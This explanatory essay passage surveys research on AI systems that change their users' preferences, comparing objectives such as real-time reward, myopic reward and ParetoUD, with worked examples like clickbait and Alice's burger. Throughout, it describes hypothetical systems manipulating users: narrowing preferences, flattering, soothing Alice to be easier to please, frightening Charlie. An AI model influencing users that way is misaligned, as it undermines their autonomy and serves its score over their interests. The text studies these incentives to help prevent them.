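A platform could help answer this question by training one recommender to maximise engagement over several months and another to maximise only the next click. It would then assign users to them at random and repeatedly ask both groups what they wanted to see. If Carroll and colleagues' simulation resembles real life, the recommender trained on long-term engagement should change people's answers more.

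## Does any choice of objective remove the risk?

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for AI systems whose users' preferences can change, and none was both safe and useful in all of their examples. Some objectives lead a system to influence people in ways they might object to, while others make it so cautious that it often does nothing. The examples are deliberately simple, so they prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would or rule out a better objective. Still, they make it doubtful that a developer could remove the risk just by choosing static or dynamic alignment.

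### Static or dynamic?

The forum essay that introduced the two terms argues for dynamic alignment, mainly because it leaves people freer. A static system that influences people would push them to keep wanting one thing, whereas a dynamic system can let them want anything that is easy enough to provide. The author also thinks human morality tends to improve over time, as people come to care about more of those around them. If so, a widely used system that kept today's values could slow that improvement, even if people were free to replace it.

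*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) supports this worry with a mathematical model of people who use personal assistants while social norms change. A highly personalised assistant that represents its user's past values may slow the user's adjustment to new norms. The result is about a simplified model, not real users, and slower adjustment is a loss only if the new norms are better.

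The argument about freedom is weaker than it looks, because a dynamic system may serve any preference and still have an incentive to produce the one that is easiest to satisfy. This happened to Bob under real-time reward. In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation, the recommender that planned ahead left its users with a similarly narrow range of preferences.

Static alignment makes the most sense when later changes are likely to be harmful or induced. The essay describes a hypothetical AI that warns people away from a nuclear waste site for many generations. Anyone who wants to change its goal probably means harm, so a fixed goal seems safer. The author still prefers a dynamic system with strong protection against attackers, because people in the future may have good reasons to change how it gives warnings or whom it lets in. When a system might have changed what someone wants, relying on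 their earlier preferences has an advantage, because the system could not have tampered with those. But the person may be better off without those preferences, as when Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist.

A dynamic system also has to decide which current preference to follow when they conflict, as when the person who resolved to exercise every day now wants to go to bed. The system could follow the stronger desire, the one that is better for them in the long run, the one they will probably have later, or the one they would have after a lot of thought. Following the stronger desire adds little, since the person would have gone to bed without the system. The person could choose a general rule for such conflicts, but their preference about the rule might change too.

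A dynamic system also needs information about people to keep up with what they want. People can volunteer it, or the system can infer it from their conversations, browsing and location, and perhaps one day from their brain activity. The same data could reveal things they never agreed to share, and would be valuable to attackers. A static system can work with less information, but if it has an incentive to stop people from changing their minds, it also has a reason to monitor them for signs that they are about to do so.

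Even accurate records of what people choose can be misleading. *SPEAR* (2026), which proposes principles for working with AI agents, describes a user who tells an agent to use their personal card just this once because their company payment account is unavailable. The agent suggests the same card next time, and the user accepts because it is convenient. Soon they are routinely paying their employer's bills and claiming the money back. An agent that treated each acceptance as a current preference would not detect a problem. *SPEAR* recommends keeping preferences and permissions in a form people can edit, and giving them opportunities to reconsider.

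Keswani and colleagues consider whether to follow a person's earlier preferences, their later ones or some combination, and conclude that the right choice depends on why the preferences changed. Neither static nor dynamic alignment, as the essay defines them, takes the reason for the change into account.

### Time horizons and clickbait

Real-time reward can make it worthwhile for a system to change people over a long period, so developers might try making systems plan less far ahead. This removes some kinds of influence. If changing someone's mind takes ten steps, a system that plans only five steps ahead can't do it in that time. There may also be too little time for influence to be worthwhile, as in Bob's case when only one or two steps count.

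However, a short horizon also leaves out the later harms of influence. Carroll and colleagues' example is clickbait, which gets a click now but makes readers lose faith in the site. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader who trusts a site gives an ordinary news story 5 points and a clickbait story 8. Once the reader has seen clickbait, they give everything the site shows afterwards only 2.

A system that counts only the next step shows clickbait, because 8 is more than 5. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait earns 8 + 9 × 2 = 26, while showing only news earns 50. The longer horizon therefore removes the incentive to start with clickbait, but the best ten-step plan still ends with it. Showing news nine times and then clickbait once earns 53, because losing trust at the last step can't reduce later earnings. A system that replans at every step, always looking at least two steps ahead,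 never reaches that last step and keeps showing news.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that the test succeeded. They warn that a longer horizon might also let a recommender discover how to get people addicted, which takes more time than writing a misleading headline. It is still unclear whether real recommenders learn to do this.

There may be no simple rule for choosing a safe horizon. In one constructed example, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing the person loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Raising the horizon from 5 to 10 would therefore create an incentive to influence the person, and raising it further to 20 would remove that incentive. A system capable of many kinds of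 influence might have a different range for each.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016 YouTube chose each video using a prediction of how long the user would watch during the whole session. The system picked one video at a time, but its prediction depended on what happened afterwards, including its own later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining such a system on its own results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it comes to behave as if it had planned the whole session. Real predictions are less accurate, and platforms filter and reorder recommendations, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

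### Five other objectives

Real-time, final and initial reward can all create influence incentives. The table summarises the other five objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

| Objective | How it scores actions | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | By the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gaining by changing the preferences that do the scoring | Ignores the objections of the person the system creates |
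| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, which the system must leave to develop naturally | Any influence on preferences | Forbids helpful influence too |
| Myopic reward | By current preferences, for the next step only | Plans that pay off later | Allows clickbait and other quick influence |
| Privileged reward | By one version of the person that developers choose | Gaining by creating a version that is easier to please | Developers may choose badly, and the system may still change people |
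| ParetoUD | By every version the person could become, each with a veto | Doing worse than inaction by any version's standards | Often allows only inaction |

The natural shifts objective was one of those that protected the original Bob, but it fails for Derek, who would hate being a poet. Without the assistant, Derek would have kept wanting to write poetry and never done it. The system therefore scores his whole life by that ambition, so it pushes him into poetry and gives his misery no weight. The objective also fails with clickbait. Readers would have kept trusting the site if it had shown them only news, so the system scores every story as a trusting reader would and never stops showing clickbait.

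Constrained real-time reward avoids these results, but it also prevents Diana's personal trainer from nudging her to exercise. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing. The system also couldn't help someone who was developing a gambling habit without its influence, because it would have to let that change happen.

Myopic reward gives a system no reason to turn the original Bob into a conspiracy theorist, since he would hate the next step. Once he is one, though, he would most like to see another conspiracy theory next, so the system keeps him as he is. Myopic reward can also encourage flattery, which needs only one reply to work.

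With privileged reward, developers might choose the version of a person who is calm, well informed and has thought things through. Nobody can consult that person, and some philosophers would require them to know everything. Choosing a version that does exist is no easier in general. Most people would choose the original Bob over the conspiracy theorist, but many would choose the energetic Diana over the tired one. Privileged reward can also lead to outcomes like Derek's, because initial reward is the special case in which developers choose the person as they were at the start.

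ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. "UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable", which means that every version of the person the system could bring about must rate its policy at least as highly as inaction:

expected total score of the policy, judged by θ ≥ expected total score of inaction, judged by θ, for every reachable θ

Among the policies that pass, the system chooses a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that it can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Unlike the constrained objective, ParetoUD allows influence that all the versions agree is good. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided would be the worst outcome, so an AI may persuade Taylor to choose either career. But the rule doesn't determine which one, and leaving someone's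 career to an arbitrary tie-break seems a poor way to respect their preferences.

ParetoUD also lets Charlie's assistant frighten him into drinking more water. The original Charlie gets the amount he wanted, and the anxious Charlie would be even less happy drinking less. Every version of him therefore prefers the result, although many people would call the method manipulative. The rule compares outcomes and has no separate test for how the system brought them about.

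More often, the veto stops the system from doing anything. The system then does nothing for Bob, which seems right, but also nothing for Diana, which many people would regret. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often lead to inaction in real situations too. This problem could get worse as AI systems become more persuasive, because a system that can change someone in more ways gives a veto to more possible versions of that person. Carroll and colleagues reply that if no useful policy survives the veto, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

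All of these calculations also assume that the system knows what each version of a person would want and how that person would change. Real systems would have to learn this from limited and biased evidence. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

### Norms for a good assistant

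*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and revise them as they learn and reflect. A single score for someone's preferences may be good enough for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually say how they weigh quality against price, but it is a poor guide to how an assistant should treat someone for years.

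A general assistant that adds up its scores across tasks may also have an incentive to influence which tasks people give it. If it scores high for booking a hotel in Paris and low for trying to book one on a remote island where everything is full, it could do better by talking the user into Paris. A possible remedy is to give it preferences only within each task. It would try hard to book whichever trip the user chose, but would not prefer being asked for one over the other. This could remove the incentive to change the request, although the system might still change the user's tastes by accident. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it remains unclear how to build such preferences into systems at scale.

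Their broader proposal is to align each system with norms for its role. A good assistant admits that it may not know what someone wants, helps them make an informed choice without pretending that one option is best, and respects their autonomy. It recognises that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, and it lets those values change through exploration and reflection without manipulating or restricting them. The people affected should agree on the norms, which could differ between, for example, an assistant and a content moderator.

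Developers could train an assistant on people's judgments of how well it meets these norms. In a sense they already do, since people who compare chatbot responses often judge whether the responses are helpful, harmless and truthful instead of saying what they personally want, so the proposal is more practical than it sounds. But a system can learn to impress those judges, as it can with any human feedback. Someone must also decide what counts as manipulation to apply the norm against it, and philosophers still disagree about that.

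### Limits on how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran keep an objective, an estimate of the person's well-being over time, but limit how a system may pursue it. They propose five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** The system shouldn't create too much conflict between someone's momentary wants, goals, commitments and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** Looking back, the person shouldn't strongly prefer some other course that was readily available.
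- **Bounded influence:** The system shouldn't change preferences too far or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** The system shouldn't worsen factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** The less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

For the third constraint, let Δ(t) be the distance between the average preferences that the model predicts at time t with the system and those it predicts under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The system must satisfy

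Δ(t) < δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

where δ limits the speed of change and B limits the total. This allows moderate changes that a ban on all influence would forbid. As written, though, it compares averages. A system that was equally likely to push someone towards either of two opposite extremes could leave the average where it was and pass.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because a system can change the person who looks back. The other constraints, if set well, limit how far the system could go. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the limits, the baseline or how to measure each quantity. They also admit that no intervention is a bad standard of comparison when a person's existing path involves addiction or violence. They suggest stricter requirements for systems that interact with people for a long time or influence them heavily, so a spam filter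 would need less supervision.

### What should Alice's assistant do?

Suppose Alice asked her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but now she wants it to order a burger. Her doctor may have told her that her health problem is gone, she may be tired and hungry after a bad day, or the assistant may have spent months soothing her worries because that made her more satisfied. An assistant that serves her original preferences refuses in all three cases, while one that follows her latest request orders the burger in all three.

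Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' good assistant would presumably order the burger after the good news from the doctor. On the bad day, it could remind Alice of what she had asked for and why, and check whether she had really changed her mind. It is less clear what it should do if she insisted. Refusing would protect her health, which may matter more to her than this one request, but ordering would respect her autonomy. The months of soothing are a clearer case, because a good assistant would never have soothed her to make her easier to please.

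Kanwal and Tran's constraints also allow the burger after the doctor's news, because Alice's preference changed when she learned something true. On the bad day, her craving conflicts with her commitment to her health, which counts against ordering. But one burger changes little, so whether the constraints allow it depends on how much conflict the designers chose to tolerate. The constraints would forbid the assistant from falsely telling her that fast food is harmless. They might not stop it from gradually soothing her with true statements, if the total change stayed within the limit and a contented Alice approved of it afterwards.

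Both proposals can treat the three cases differently because they consider how Alice came to want the burger. The assistant would therefore need to know why she wants it, and she might not say. *SPEAR*'s editable records could help by letting her review her rule about unhealthy food at a calm moment. She could delete the rule after seeing her doctor, or keep it and allow herself one burger a month.

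### When an operator asks for persuasion

Even if developers found an objective that gave an assistant no reason of its own to influence its user, the assistant could still follow someone else's instruction to do so. For example, a burger chain could pay for Alice's assistant and tell it to make her want burgers.

Carroll and colleagues point out that influencing people in a chosen direction is already quite easy, since a developer can reward a system for doing it. Companies do this to increase engagement and purchases, and others do it to improve learning or emotional well-being. Stopping a system from influencing people in unwanted ways as a side effect is much harder, and the eight objectives address this problem.

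Protecting Alice from the burger chain would require limits on what operators can ask for. A norm that assistants must not manipulate their users could be one such limit, as long as the operator couldn't switch it off. Requiring assistants to say only accurate things would also help, and a similar instruction made AI systems much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. But an assistant could still tempt Alice with the many true and appetising things there are to say about burgers.
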